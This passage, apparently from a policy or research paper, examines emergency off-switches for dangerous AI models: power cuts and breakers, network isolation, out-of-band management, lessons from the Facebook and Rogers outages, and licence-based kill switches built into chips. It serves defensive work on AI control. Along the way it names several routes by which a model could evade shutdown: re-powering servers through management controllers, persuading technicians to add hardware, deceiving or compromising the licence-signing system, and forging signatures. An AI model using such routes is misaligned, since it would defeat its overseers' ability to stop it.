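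*Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports on the orders issued in the summer of 2026 as heat strained the grid. During a heatwave that July, the Department of Energy told East Coast datacentres to use their backup generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The government could ask datacentres to leave the grid at short notice, but this was far from a shutdown, because the aim was to free electricity for air conditioning while the computers kept running.

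Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" and expect that, if private firms refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts. A new legal power over utilities would help little, because the datacentre's backup generators would keep running even if the utility obeyed within minutes. An order to the datacentre operator would be more useful, since the operator can open breakers downstream of the backup supply. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

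### Campuses with their own power stations

A utility cannot cut off a datacentre that does not use its electricity. Axios cites 12 projects in which on-site generation is the primary supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts (GW) of announced capacity. Developers of a wider group of 59 datacentres, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, plan to build their own generation from sources such as gas turbines and fuel cells. Developers do this mainly to avoid waiting years for a grid connection.

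The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that he expects much of the planned off-grid capacity not to materialise, and off-grid sites can later join the grid, as xAI's Colossus 1 did after starting on mobile gas turbines. Even so, new plans have continued to appear. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW gas-powered campus in West Texas, equal to more than two-thirds of the combined capacity of the 12 projects Axios counted. Microsoft and Chevron are developing a campus of about 2 GW some 30 miles away.

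The last rung of the Brown ladder is not available for such a campus. The nearest equivalent is cutting the gas, which a pipeline company could do from outside the fence. But if the site keeps diesel generators in reserve, they could keep it running after a gas cut, just as they could after a grid cut. When the Virginia site lost its turbines, it ran on diesel for a day, and its computers could still operate.

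On-site power can also fail by accident. A Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Such failures do little for emergency shutdown, which has to work when people choose to use it.

One advantage of isolating a campus from the public grid is that shutting it down cannot raise the grid's frequency. The sudden loss of demand still affects the campus's own turbines, so its designers need to protect them. A campus that generates its own power but keeps a grid connection could have both problems.

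Control over an isolated campus rests almost entirely with its operator. A bill introduced in January 2026 would go further by exempting electricity suppliers that stay off the main grid from federal regulation, according to Reason's *Data centers use lots of electricity* (2026). A dependable way to cut power inside the building matters more at these sites than at sites on the grid, because no utility can disconnect them if the operator fails to act.

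### Emergency power-off circuits and rack switches

Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off (EPO) circuit, which disconnects the equipment in the room, usually when somebody presses a button near the exit. In the US, the rules for these circuits come from the National Electrical Code, a model code that local authorities can adopt as law. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, section 645.10 of the code requires an approved means of disconnecting all electronic equipment in the room or in designated zones within it. A similar control must disconnect the dedicated cooling systems and close the fire and smoke dampers.

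The code was written with fires in mind. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* explains that emergency crews entering the room need a fast, simple way to make sure that the electrical system is dead. A control that left the UPS feeding the equipment would not protect a firefighter, so it has to cut that supply too, which is close to what an AI shutdown needs.

But a datacentre does not have to have an EPO button. Article 645 lets owners use more flexible wiring, especially under raised floors, if they meet its conditions, which include the means of disconnection. EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* points out that owners who do not want these conditions can follow the rest of the code instead. *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a message on a network operators' mailing list, traces the arrangement to IBM, which wanted alternative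 wiring methods for its mainframes in the 1950s.

A "critical operations data system", which must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity, is also exempt from the remote controls. Business continuity could plausibly cover a commercial AI service. To qualify, the owner needs an approved procedure for removing power, qualified staff available at all times, smoke detection, fire suppression and suitable cabling. A large AI site may therefore lawfully have no button, but under this exemption it must have people on duty who know how to turn the room off. They could be an adequate substitute if they practise and can reach the breakers quickly.

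An EPO button usually triggers a separate device that interrupts the main current. The NFPA, the fire-protection association that publishes the code, defines a remote disconnect control as a device and circuit that operates the disconnecting means through a relay or equivalent. The button's independence therefore depends on the wiring between it and the breaker. A hard-wired relay works whatever software is running elsewhere in the building. If the signal passes through a building-management computer that the model can reach, the button fails the independence test.

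Operators can also switch off individual racks or servers remotely. Some rack power strips have outlets that an engineer can control over a network, and most servers contain a management controller that can turn the machine off even if its operating system has crashed. These tools can stop one replica without affecting others, so they are a good first response, but they are a poor last resort because they depend on software and credentials. An agent with administrator access could switch the power back on, and the control plane may start a replacement replica elsewhere.

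### Making a power cut easier to use

Cutting power to a whole site stops everything in the building, which may include other tenants' systems in a colocation datacentre or systems that a hospital or utility depends on. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than people can safeguard against the risks.

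Separate circuits for AI accelerators and other computing would limit the disruption from cutting power. The electrical code already allows an EPO to cover designated zones, so the idea needs no new technology. In the Brown scenario, a landlord with separate breakers for each tenant could stop the rogue agent's racks and leave the neighbouring companies running. The extra panels and cabling cost money, and the arrangement works only if the operator keeps the two kinds of computing apart. If the control plane can place a replica on any free accelerator in the building, the zone for one model soon stops matching the machines that run it.

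A manual breaker downstream of the backup supply (UPS) would do the most to make a power cut independent of the model. Staff open it by hand and can padlock it open so that nobody restores power by mistake or by remote command. The number of breakers depends on the UPS design. A 100 MW hall with centralised units of 2 to 5 MW would need roughly 20 to 50 if each unit had one breaker, and more if every rack had two power paths. With rack-level units of 3 to 4 kW, the hall would contain at least 25,000 units. Staff could not disconnect those one by one in an emergency, so they would have to cut the feeds and wait for the batteries to run down, or use a hard-wired signal that disconnects every rack battery.

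An abrupt cut also causes problems inside the building. It erases whatever is in GPU memory, which may include evidence of what the model was doing. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* warns of extended downtime because the computers have not shut down properly. Sudden changes can damage power equipment too. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in AI demand are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out.

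A staged ramp-down reduces the load in steps, which gives the grid operator time to turn down power stations. If the grid can absorb a reduction of r megawatts per minute, turning off a load of L megawatts takes about L/r minutes. At an assumed 200 MW per minute, a 1,000 MW campus would take five minutes to turn off, and a group of sites with a combined load equal to the July 2026 loss would take 19 minutes. Restarting needs the same care, and NERC recommends that agreements with large customers specify how quickly they may reconnect.

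The drawback is that a dangerous model could use those minutes. Separate circuits would let the operator cut power to the model's racks first, then ramp down everything else or leave it running. A site might also be able to stop its accelerators immediately but keep drawing power for a few minutes by charging batteries or running load banks, devices that technicians use to test generators by turning electricity into heat. Few emergencies would need this, because most would involve far less than the thousands of megawatts that disturbed the grid in Virginia. It would matter if officials wanted to stop several very large campuses in the same region at once.

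### The breaker as a target

Making the power easier to cut also makes it easier to cut by accident or in bad faith. Accidental use of emergency power-off (EPO) buttons has historically been a major cause of datacentre outages, usually because someone mistook the button for a door release. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* reports that IT managers dread these buttons as single points of failure. Because of this concern, the 2011 National Electrical Code let owners negotiate where to put the button or, under stricter conditions, leave it out. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* quotes an explanation that moving the button would reduce "the risk of accidental or malicious power interruption".

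Remote control makes sabotage more dangerous because one intruder could affect many sites. On 21 July 2026, the day before the largest Virginia event, *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a warning that attackers could hijack cloud accounts and use the power demand of AI datacentres to attack the grid. If a central command could turn off every AI datacentre in a region, an attacker could use it in a similar way. The Virginia events were accidents, and operators brought the grid back under control within minutes, but an attacker could choose a moment when the grid was already under strain.

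An attacker would have to enter the building to use a hand-operated breaker, and could cut power to only one building at a time. The breaker is slower than a remote command and does not protect against a malicious employee. A cover and an alarm make accidental use less likely, and cameras and access records help deter deliberate misuse. Requiring two people to approve every cut would offer more protection, but on a night shift the second person might be hard to find.

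The safeguards on a power switch could depend on how much it turns off. A datacentre operator might let any trained engineer on duty open the breakers for a single AI zone, since a mistake there would interrupt one service for a few hours. Turning off a whole campus could require a second person and a call to the grid operator, with a rule that lets staff proceed if nobody answers within a set time.

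## Isolating the network without losing control of the machines

Cutting a site's network usually does less damage than cutting its power, but it doesn't shut the model down. Users lose access to the model, and agents inside the site lose the outside services they act through, but the replicas keep running with their weights in GPU memory. This confinement gives people time to investigate and preserves evidence in GPU memory that a power cut would erase.

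*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system for containing dangerous models, with separate settings for isolating a model and shutting it down. The "severed" setting blocks every channel through which the model can send or receive data but leaves the processors on, so that supervising software can examine the model's memory. The "offline" setting powers everything down and physically disconnects the network and power cables. In an ordinary datacentre, operators would reach the severed state by cutting several kinds of traffic and leaving one running.

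### What each cut stops

A large AI site runs several networks. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a reference design for cloud providers, has four. One connects customers, storage and the rest of the building, and reaches the outside world through a group of edge machines that includes the firewalls. Another links the racks of GPUs, and a third, NVLink, links the GPUs within a rack. The fourth carries management traffic, such as commands to configure a machine or switch it off. Operators with several sites often also have private links between those sites.

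| Traffic cut | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Public traffic, at the site's edge | Requests from users and remote agents; local agents' use of outside services | Replicas; agents whose tools are inside the site |
| Traffic between sites | Transfers of weights and data; orders from a central control plane | Each site on its own, including any direct public connection |
| Traffic between accelerators | Replicas that span the cut | Replicas that fit on one side of it |
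| Management traffic | Remote monitoring and remote power control | The model and its agents |

After the network is cut at the site's edge, a replica that is partway through an answer may finish it, though the answer can't reach the user. An agent whose program, tools and files are all inside the site could keep working for hours. Meanwhile, the load balancer sends the site's users to other sites, where the control plane may start more replicas to serve them.

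Cutting the links between sites prevents a site from fetching weights stored elsewhere, which helps if operators plan to shut sites down one at a time. But a central control plane may use the same links to send stop orders, so operators should send those orders before cutting the links.

Only a cut between accelerators halts computation directly, because the chips in a replica constantly exchange partial results. According to *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026), a machine that loses its network connection brings down the whole group of chips that share each step of the calculation. *LUMEN* (2026) describes how serving software stops waiting for a chip's process when these exchanges are delayed too long. However, the cut must separate chips within the same replica. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, another of the company's reference designs, NVLink connects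 all 72 GPUs in a rack, so a replica that fits in one rack would keep running after a cut between racks.

Engineers are also making replicas better at surviving lost connections. When a model runs across 32 GPUs and one fails, existing software rebuilds the whole instance, causing an outage of several minutes. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) presents a system that drops the failed GPU and continues at reduced capacity. This helps customers, but it makes severing a few links a less reliable way to halt a model, so an operator who needs certainty should cut the power to the racks.

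Management traffic needs more care because it can run over two networks. In *Network Fabrics*, the in-band network connects the software that manages the cluster and provides access to outside code repositories and data sources. The out-of-band network reaches the management ports of servers, switches and rack power strips. Cutting the in-band network could help by making it harder for the control plane to start new replicas, but the out-of-band network should stay up until the last machine is off.

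### Segments, allow-lists and one-way links

Operators can segment a network in advance by putting groups of machines on separate networks and controlling the traffic between them. If each model or customer has its own segment, staff can isolate one without disconnecting the others. CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* (2024), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies, recommends denying all traffic by default in both directions and logging all denied traffic.

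An allow-list limits a machine's outgoing connections to named destinations and blocks all others. For an agent that writes code, the list might contain one code repository and one test server. The operator can isolate the agent by emptying the list. If two agents can write to the same permitted storage service, they can exchange messages through it, so access should be read-only by default.

The machine running the agent should not enforce its own allow-list, because the agent might gain control of that machine. NVIDIA describes using a network card with its own processor as a barrier between an untrusted server and the datacentre's network. The card looks like an ordinary network card to the server, which cannot access its management functions. The operator reaches those functions over the out-of-band network.

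A cap on outgoing data can slow the copying of weights, but to cut users off from a model, an operator has to block the traffic completely, because text uses very little bandwidth. If a replica produces 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for all its users, at about four bytes each, it sends 40 kilobytes per second, which an ordinary mobile connection could carry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this fact in a proposal for checking that a site is not training a large model. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link outward could still answer text requests, but it could not efficiently join a training run spread over many sites.

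A data diode physically limits data to one direction. A site could send power and temperature readings to a control room through an outgoing diode, and nobody could use that link to send anything in. An incoming diode could carry a stop order from the control room without giving the model a way to send data out over the same link. GCSB's *Diodes*, from New Zealand's government security manual, notes that incoming and outgoing data therefore need separate paths. Owl Cyber Defense (2020), a company that promotes the technology, suggests using diodes in pairs, with fixed controls on the types of data allowed each way.

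Diodes complicate a stop order. Many common internet protocols need replies from the receiver, and Waterfall Security's *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways* explains that a diode cannot support these two-way exchanges. The control room would have to send the order repeatedly and watch the power readings on the outgoing link to see whether the order had worked.

### A separate path to the machines

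An out-of-band path lets operators manage or switch off machines without using the network or software those machines run on. It often ends at the server's management controller, which works even when the server is off. CISA (2023) warns that operators often overlook these controllers' passwords, updates and network separation. These omissions are serious because an intruder could use a controller to switch a server back on.

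The NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) compares two ways to build the management path. A physically separate network has its own switches, cables and ports, while a virtually separate one shares equipment with the ordinary network and uses software settings to keep the traffic apart. The NSA considers physical separation the most secure option, though it can be expensive.

NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* design falls between the two. The out-of-band network has its own small switches near the machines, but its traffic then joins larger switches that also carry storage and in-band traffic. That may be adequate for daily maintenance, but in an emergency, a fault in the larger switches could disable the ordinary network and the emergency path together. The 2024 CISA guidance calls for physical separation, and the cost seems justified for a path that operators may need to stop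 a dangerous model.

Separate cables are not enough if engineers still depend on the company's usual login system. CISA recommends that the login server for network equipment have no link to the main corporate identity store. It also suggests keeping local accounts for emergencies and changing their passwords after each use. The out-of-band switches need backup power that lasts at least as long as the accelerators' supply, or the replicas could keep running after remote control fails. Staff must also be able to enter the building and open a breaker when every network is down.

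Mickens and colleagues divide authority over their system among seven administrators. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. If a model deceived four of them, those four could not release it, and the other three could still isolate it. The supervising software can tighten the isolation on its own but cannot relax it.

### No shared components

The stop path should share no component with the system it stops except the device that finally interrupts the machine. To check this, an operator can list everything a stop order needs, from the engineer's login to the breaker, and compare it with a list of everything the model's service depends on or can alter. If the lists share any other item, one fault could disable both the service and its off-switch, or a model that controls that item could block the order. Developers cannot assume that their internal systems are out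 of a model's reach, since OpenAI agents got into some of the company's own research computers in July 2026.

Identity systems often fail this test. If engineers cut the network that the company's sign-on service runs on, they may lock themselves out of the emergency tools. The NSA describes shared login and logging services as an often overlooked flaw because they connect the operational and management networks.

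Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had a similar problem because it secured its systems with its own products, so a network-wide outage could remove the tools its engineers needed to fix it. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which reached few tools. After two global outages in late 2025, the company built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

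Badge readers that check every card against a central server can't do so once the network is isolated. A reader that stores a local list of authorised staff would still work, as would a mechanical key.

Monitoring is harder to separate because staff want to see everything on one screen. Readings that travel over the ordinary network disappear when someone cuts it, leaving staff to guess whether the replicas are still running. Monitoring can also cause a loss of control, as when OpenAI's new monitoring service overloaded the control plane in December 2024. NVIDIA starts from the principle that "the machine is untrustworthy" and requires its management software to monitor machines only by out-of-band methods.

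The model itself could be a shared component if engineers use it to diagnose faults or write commands during an incident. They would need instructions they could follow without it, preferably on paper.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, now Meta, accidentally cut its own network worldwide. Facebook (2021) published an engineering account the next day. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the private network linking its datacentres, took down every backbone connection. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug.

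An automatic safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer queries to the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. When the DNS servers at these sites lose contact with the datacentres, they stop advertising their addresses to the rest of the internet, because the loss normally indicates a bad connection. This time all the sites lost contact together, so they all stopped advertising their addresses. The servers still worked, but the rest of the internet could not reach them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says it was as if someone had "pulled the cables" from the datacentres all at once.

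Facebook's engineers could not repair the fault remotely because both the main and out-of-band networks were down, and the loss of DNS broke many of their internal tools. The company sent engineers to the datacentres, but the buildings are hard to enter, and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, puts the outage at about six hours.

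Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees could not enter their offices because their digital badges had stopped working, and Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* reports that engineers could not get into the datacentres. Facebook itself mentions only the extra time needed to activate secure access procedures. It also judged that the daily benefit of strong security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a reasonable choice for a social network, but an AI company that may need to reach its machines within minutes might choose differently.

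The datacentres stayed on during the outage. Individual sites reported that their power use fell by tens of megawatts, which suggests that much of the equipment was running mostly idle. If those machines had been serving a dangerous model, the outage would have cut off public access to it, but engineers could not have switched it off remotely.

The outage suggests that operators should test the out-of-band path with the main network off. Before the outage, Facebook regularly practised losing a service, a datacentre or an entire region, but it had never simulated the loss of its backbone. The outage also suggests that emergency instructions should give numerical addresses so that engineers can use them without DNS. Each site also needs somebody on duty who can reach the breakers and has the authority to open them, because sending people from elsewhere takes too long.

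Fred Cohen, a security consultant, told Communications of the ACM that no single act should have such large consequences. That principle is hard to apply to off-switches, because stopping a model everywhere at once requires something close to a single act. One compromise would be an order that isolates every segment serving one model but cannot affect other segments or the out-of-band networks. A mistaken order would then interrupt only one service, and engineers could still reverse it.

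Operators must also decide what a site does when it loses contact with its controllers. In Guillotine, the control console and the supervising processors exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. If Facebook had used such a rule and sent the signals over its backbone, the maintenance error could have powered down its datacentres worldwide. Guillotine's console has dedicated connections to the processors, so a failure in the wider network should not trigger a shutdown.

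Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, had a similar failure nine months after Facebook's. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that the company's management network depended on the core network that had crashed. Staff also relied on Rogers' own phone and internet services, so the company had to send them SIM cards from other operators. Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they could not read the failed routers' error logs. Rogers has since built a physically separate management network. In a July 2026 filing listed in the CRTC's *General Information*, the company told its regulator that it had carried out all the recommended measures.

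### What a network cut can miss

A large site may have connections from several carriers, and *Network Fabrics* recommends at least two outside links even for one cluster. The Brown University paper warns that officials who force a disconnection from outside the site may miss one of the paths. The site's own staff can disconnect it more easily if all outside traffic passes through the same edge machines, where they can block it whichever carrier owns the cable. They still need an accurate record of every link that bypasses those machines.

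Xona Partners recommends that telecommunications operators back up the out-of-band path to critical sites with secure connections from other carriers, and suggests satellites for remote sites. These links keep engineers in control when the main network fails, but each cellular modem or satellite dish is also a route out of the building. Even a slow link could carry the 40 kilobytes per second of text in the earlier example.

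An emergency link should therefore connect only to management equipment and accept only administrators' commands. CISA also advises blocking management connections between devices, so that an intruder who controls one device cannot use it to reach the others. Mickens and colleagues recommend that people periodically check the site for added hardware, since a model might persuade a technician to install some.

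Cutting the local network does not stop agents running on outside machines. Cutting it too soon could even make them harder to stop, because the operator may need the same connection to revoke their passwords at outside services. The operator should revoke those passwords first or keep the tools for doing so at another site.

Because isolation leaves the site's replicas running, the order should also set a time when staff will cut the power unless the people in charge decide otherwise.

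## Off-switches built into the chips

Cutting power or isolating a network requires knowing where the machines are, so neither method works on accelerators that thieves or smugglers have taken to an unknown place and loaded with a copied model. A switch inside the chip could still disable these accelerators, but only if it works without receiving a signal. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in an unknown place, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

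He therefore proposes a deadman's switch, which stops the machine unless permission keeps arriving. Someone holding a stolen chip could block an "off" signal, but blocking permission would only stop the chip sooner. The permission is a licence, a short message digitally signed by an authoriser, which can stop a chip by no longer signing licences for it. The authoriser signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create new signatures. The authoriser could be a regulator, a group of governments or a developer that wants control over its own chips.

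### Licences checked by firmware

The quickest way to introduce licences is through firmware, the low-level software built into a device. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a scheme that relies on security features NVIDIA's H100 accelerator already seems to have. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a set number of clock cycles, the basic time steps of the chip's operation. The firmware checks the licence's signature, the chip's identity, and that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted before. It then counts down the cycles, and at zero the chip halts until it receives another licence. Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly eight days at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles per second.

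This approach could cover chips that customers already own. Petrie estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop and that deployment could begin within a year, compared with two to four years for a hardware version. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers such retrofits especially valuable because manufacturers are producing more and more chips with no such mechanism. It also mentions a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock extra functions on Intel chips.

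Owners would have to install the update, so a government would need to compel or reward them. Owners might then try to reinstall older firmware that has no licence check. The H100 prevents such rollbacks with a stored version number that can only go up. A similar counter could record used licences, but the chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of suitable memory. If so, each licence would have to last longer, which would delay a shutdown.

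Owners could also stockpile licences and keep their chips running after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after receiving attestation, a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier ones.

Firmware licensing is also still vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends such firmware, but only as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That would help with export controls, but a model may need only a few working chips to keep running.

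### Petrie's security blocks

Petrie's 2025 design moves the licence check from firmware into the chip's circuits. Each accelerator would contain thousands of independent "security blocks" scattered among its computing circuits. Each block does a small job that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing it when its permission runs out. The process has six steps:

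1. The chip powers on with every block's allowance at zero, so it cannot compute.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it will use only once. The chip's owner forwards the nonces to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to produce a signed licence for each nonce.
4. The block checks the licence against its current nonce and a public key wired into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
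5. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block performs.
6. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls until another valid licence arrives.

The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The block stores no secret that an attacker could extract, because the public key can only check signatures. The circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip need no special protection, since an altered message would fail the check.

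Petrie argues that the blocks reverse attackers' usual advantage of needing to find only one weakness, because an attacker has to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the chip. If an attacker has to bypass 10,000 blocks and has an independent 99.9% chance of safely bypassing each one, the chance of unlocking the whole chip is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. At 99.99% per block, the attacker would unlock more than a third of the chips. The protection therefore depends on each block being reasonably hard to defeat, and on attackers having no method that works on all of them at once.

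### The arithmetic

Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates in a compact design. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough. Designers would also need to guard against attackers who learn secrets by measuring a chip's power use or cause errors by disturbing its voltage. But even blocks four times as large would use only 2% of the chip's transistors, so space is unlikely to be the deciding factor. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical design, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate customers from using the chip.

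He puts the chance that a new nonce matches one the authoriser has already approved at about 10⁻²⁵. Such a match would let somebody reuse the old licence. His footnote assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. Those numbers give 3.65 × 10¹² licences, a tenth of the total he states. The total is correct for 10,000 blocks per chip:

10⁴ blocks × 10⁶ chips × 2 licences per day × 1,825 days = 3.65 × 10¹³ licences

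Dividing this by the 2¹²⁸ possible nonces gives about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁵, or a tenth of that with 1,000 blocks. The error makes no practical difference, because even if an attacker made one block generate a new nonce every second for a year, the chance of a match would be only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A faulty random number generator is a more realistic danger, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and building some blocks that use a stored counter instead.

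The number of blocks has more effect on how much data leaves the site. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which roughly fits a chip with 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes per renewal, and a site with 100,000 accelerators would send 16 gigabytes. An ordinary datacentre could easily send that much, but doing so would be awkward for a site that operators have deliberately isolated, because stolen data could be disguised as random numbers.

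### Counting operations instead of hours

A security block measures work, so a licence has no fixed expiry time. If a licence allows A operations and the block can perform R per second at full speed, a block working at a fraction u of full speed will run for

t = A / (uR)

A licence that lasts one day at full speed lasts four days at 25% and ten days at 10%. A lightly used chip could therefore keep running a model long after the authoriser expected it to stop. Blocks with different jobs would also run out at different times, and the chip would start to fail when the busiest blocks ran out.

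Unused allowance can build up too, because each licence adds to whatever is left. Suppose a chip runs at 10% of full speed but receives enough allowance each day to run at full speed. After 30 days it has saved enough for 27 days at full speed, or 270 days at its usual pace. Designers could prevent this by capping the allowance that a block can store. Or the authoriser could issue licences in proportion to reported use, but it would then have to trust the reports.

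Chips can measure clock cycles, energy or data transfers. Petrie's firmware scheme counts clock cycles, partly because they track time in use more closely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that measuring several quantities would make tampering harder.

A power cut wipes the remaining allowance under both designs. Operators who can reach the building could therefore cut the power instead of waiting for a long licence to run out. Neither restoring the electricity nor using the control plane would restart the model until the authoriser signed new licences. The disadvantage is that every ordinary restart also needs new licences, so a blackout that takes down communications could leave a healthy site unable to resume work.

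### How long a licence should last

A chip that runs at full speed and has its allowance restored to L hours every r hours always has between L − r and L hours left. It can keep running through any communications outage shorter than L − r hours, but it may take up to L hours to stop after the authoriser stops signing. With a 24-hour allowance renewed every 12 hours, the chip can run through any outage shorter than 12 hours and takes up to 24 hours to stop. Hourly renewals would raise the outage limit to 23 hours, but the chip could still take up to 24 hours to stop.

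If chips had needed a new licence every hour, the Facebook and Rogers outages would have shut down every licensed chip that depended on those companies' networks. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as emergency routes for delivering new ones. However, an agent breaking into hospitals could do a great deal of harm before its licence expired.

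Chip licences therefore seem best suited as a slow backstop for machines that nobody can find or reach. For other machines, operators can revoke credentials, stop replicas or open breakers much sooner. Licences could also be longer for chips in a guarded datacentre with good manual breakers, and shorter for chips exported to a country with a high risk of theft.

A chip could also slow down when its licence expires. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND that would reduce an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. This would make a missed renewal less disruptive, but the model would still be running.

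### Who might try to defeat it

Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret, non-governmental, billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He also considers a harder case, in which a government openly attacks chips it possesses.

| Attack | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Reusing a licence | A new nonce for every licence |
| Running work on parts of the chip that no block controls | An audit of the chip's layout |
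| Disturbing the chip so that a licence check gives the wrong result | Thousands of separate checks at random times; detectors that reset the allowance |
| Editing the circuits | Very small features; security circuits right beside circuits the chip needs |
| Adding a backdoor during design or manufacture | Audits of the design; taking apart a sample of finished chips |
| Forging signatures | Several types of block that rely on different cryptography |

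Ansari argues that companies would mostly look for logical flaws, while well-funded groups might also attack some chips physically. A government laboratory could edit a chip's circuits, but doing so to thousands would be too expensive. It could do more damage by inserting a backdoor at the factory, which would affect a whole production run. For states, Ansari's standard requires tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. That may be enough to support a treaty, but it would not shut down the chips in an emergency.

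A model running on the chip cannot rewire transistors, and the public key and licence check are not software it could change, so the design passes the independence test at the chip itself. The authoriser is more exposed, because it would need to automate most of its signing to handle thousands of chips. If a model got into the signing system, it could approve its own licences. It might also deceive the staff into continuing to renew them. The signing system therefore needs the same separation from the model's service as any other stop path.

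### If someone can forge the signatures

Someone who can forge the authoriser's signature could license every block that uses the same signature method, no matter how many blocks there are. Petrie's main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which is already common.

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, made this risk more prominent. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that currently protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and reported that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

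The statement does not show that anyone can forge an ECDSA signature or a chip licence. The weaknesses might be in encryption rather than signatures, or might not lead to a practical attack. But the statement does not rule out a weakness in ECDSA, since ECDSA is in use today and is not one of the post-quantum standards.

Fixing any such weakness would mean replacing the chip, because the signature check in a security block is part of the circuit, whereas a website can switch to another algorithm through a software update. The discovery also affects the independence test. If AI models can find weaknesses in cryptography, designers have to consider whether the model they want to stop could forge its own licences.

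Petrie recommends mixing several types of block in each chip, some with quantum-resistant signatures and some with secret keys that the authoriser shares in advance. He also describes a block that uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. An attacker who saw 100 licences would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits to forge the next one. At one second per guess, trying all 2²⁵ possibilities would take about a year.

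Blocks like this would keep working even if every signature method failed, but they have a limited supply of secret bits. Petrie therefore gives them monthly licences and assumes that the chip rarely restarts. If these were the only blocks still secure, a shutdown that normally takes a day could take a month.

### Control of the signing keys

Someone who stole the private key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Replacing the key after a theft would be difficult because the matching public key is part of the circuit. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the private key in several places and storing the key itself in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. Using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage from a single theft.

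The authoriser could also require at least k of n key holders to sign each licence, so a thief would need k keys to forge one. The chips would stop if n − k + 1 holders refused to sign or lost their keys, because fewer than k would remain. If five of seven must sign, three can force a stop, which is the same split that Mickens and colleagues chose for Guillotine.

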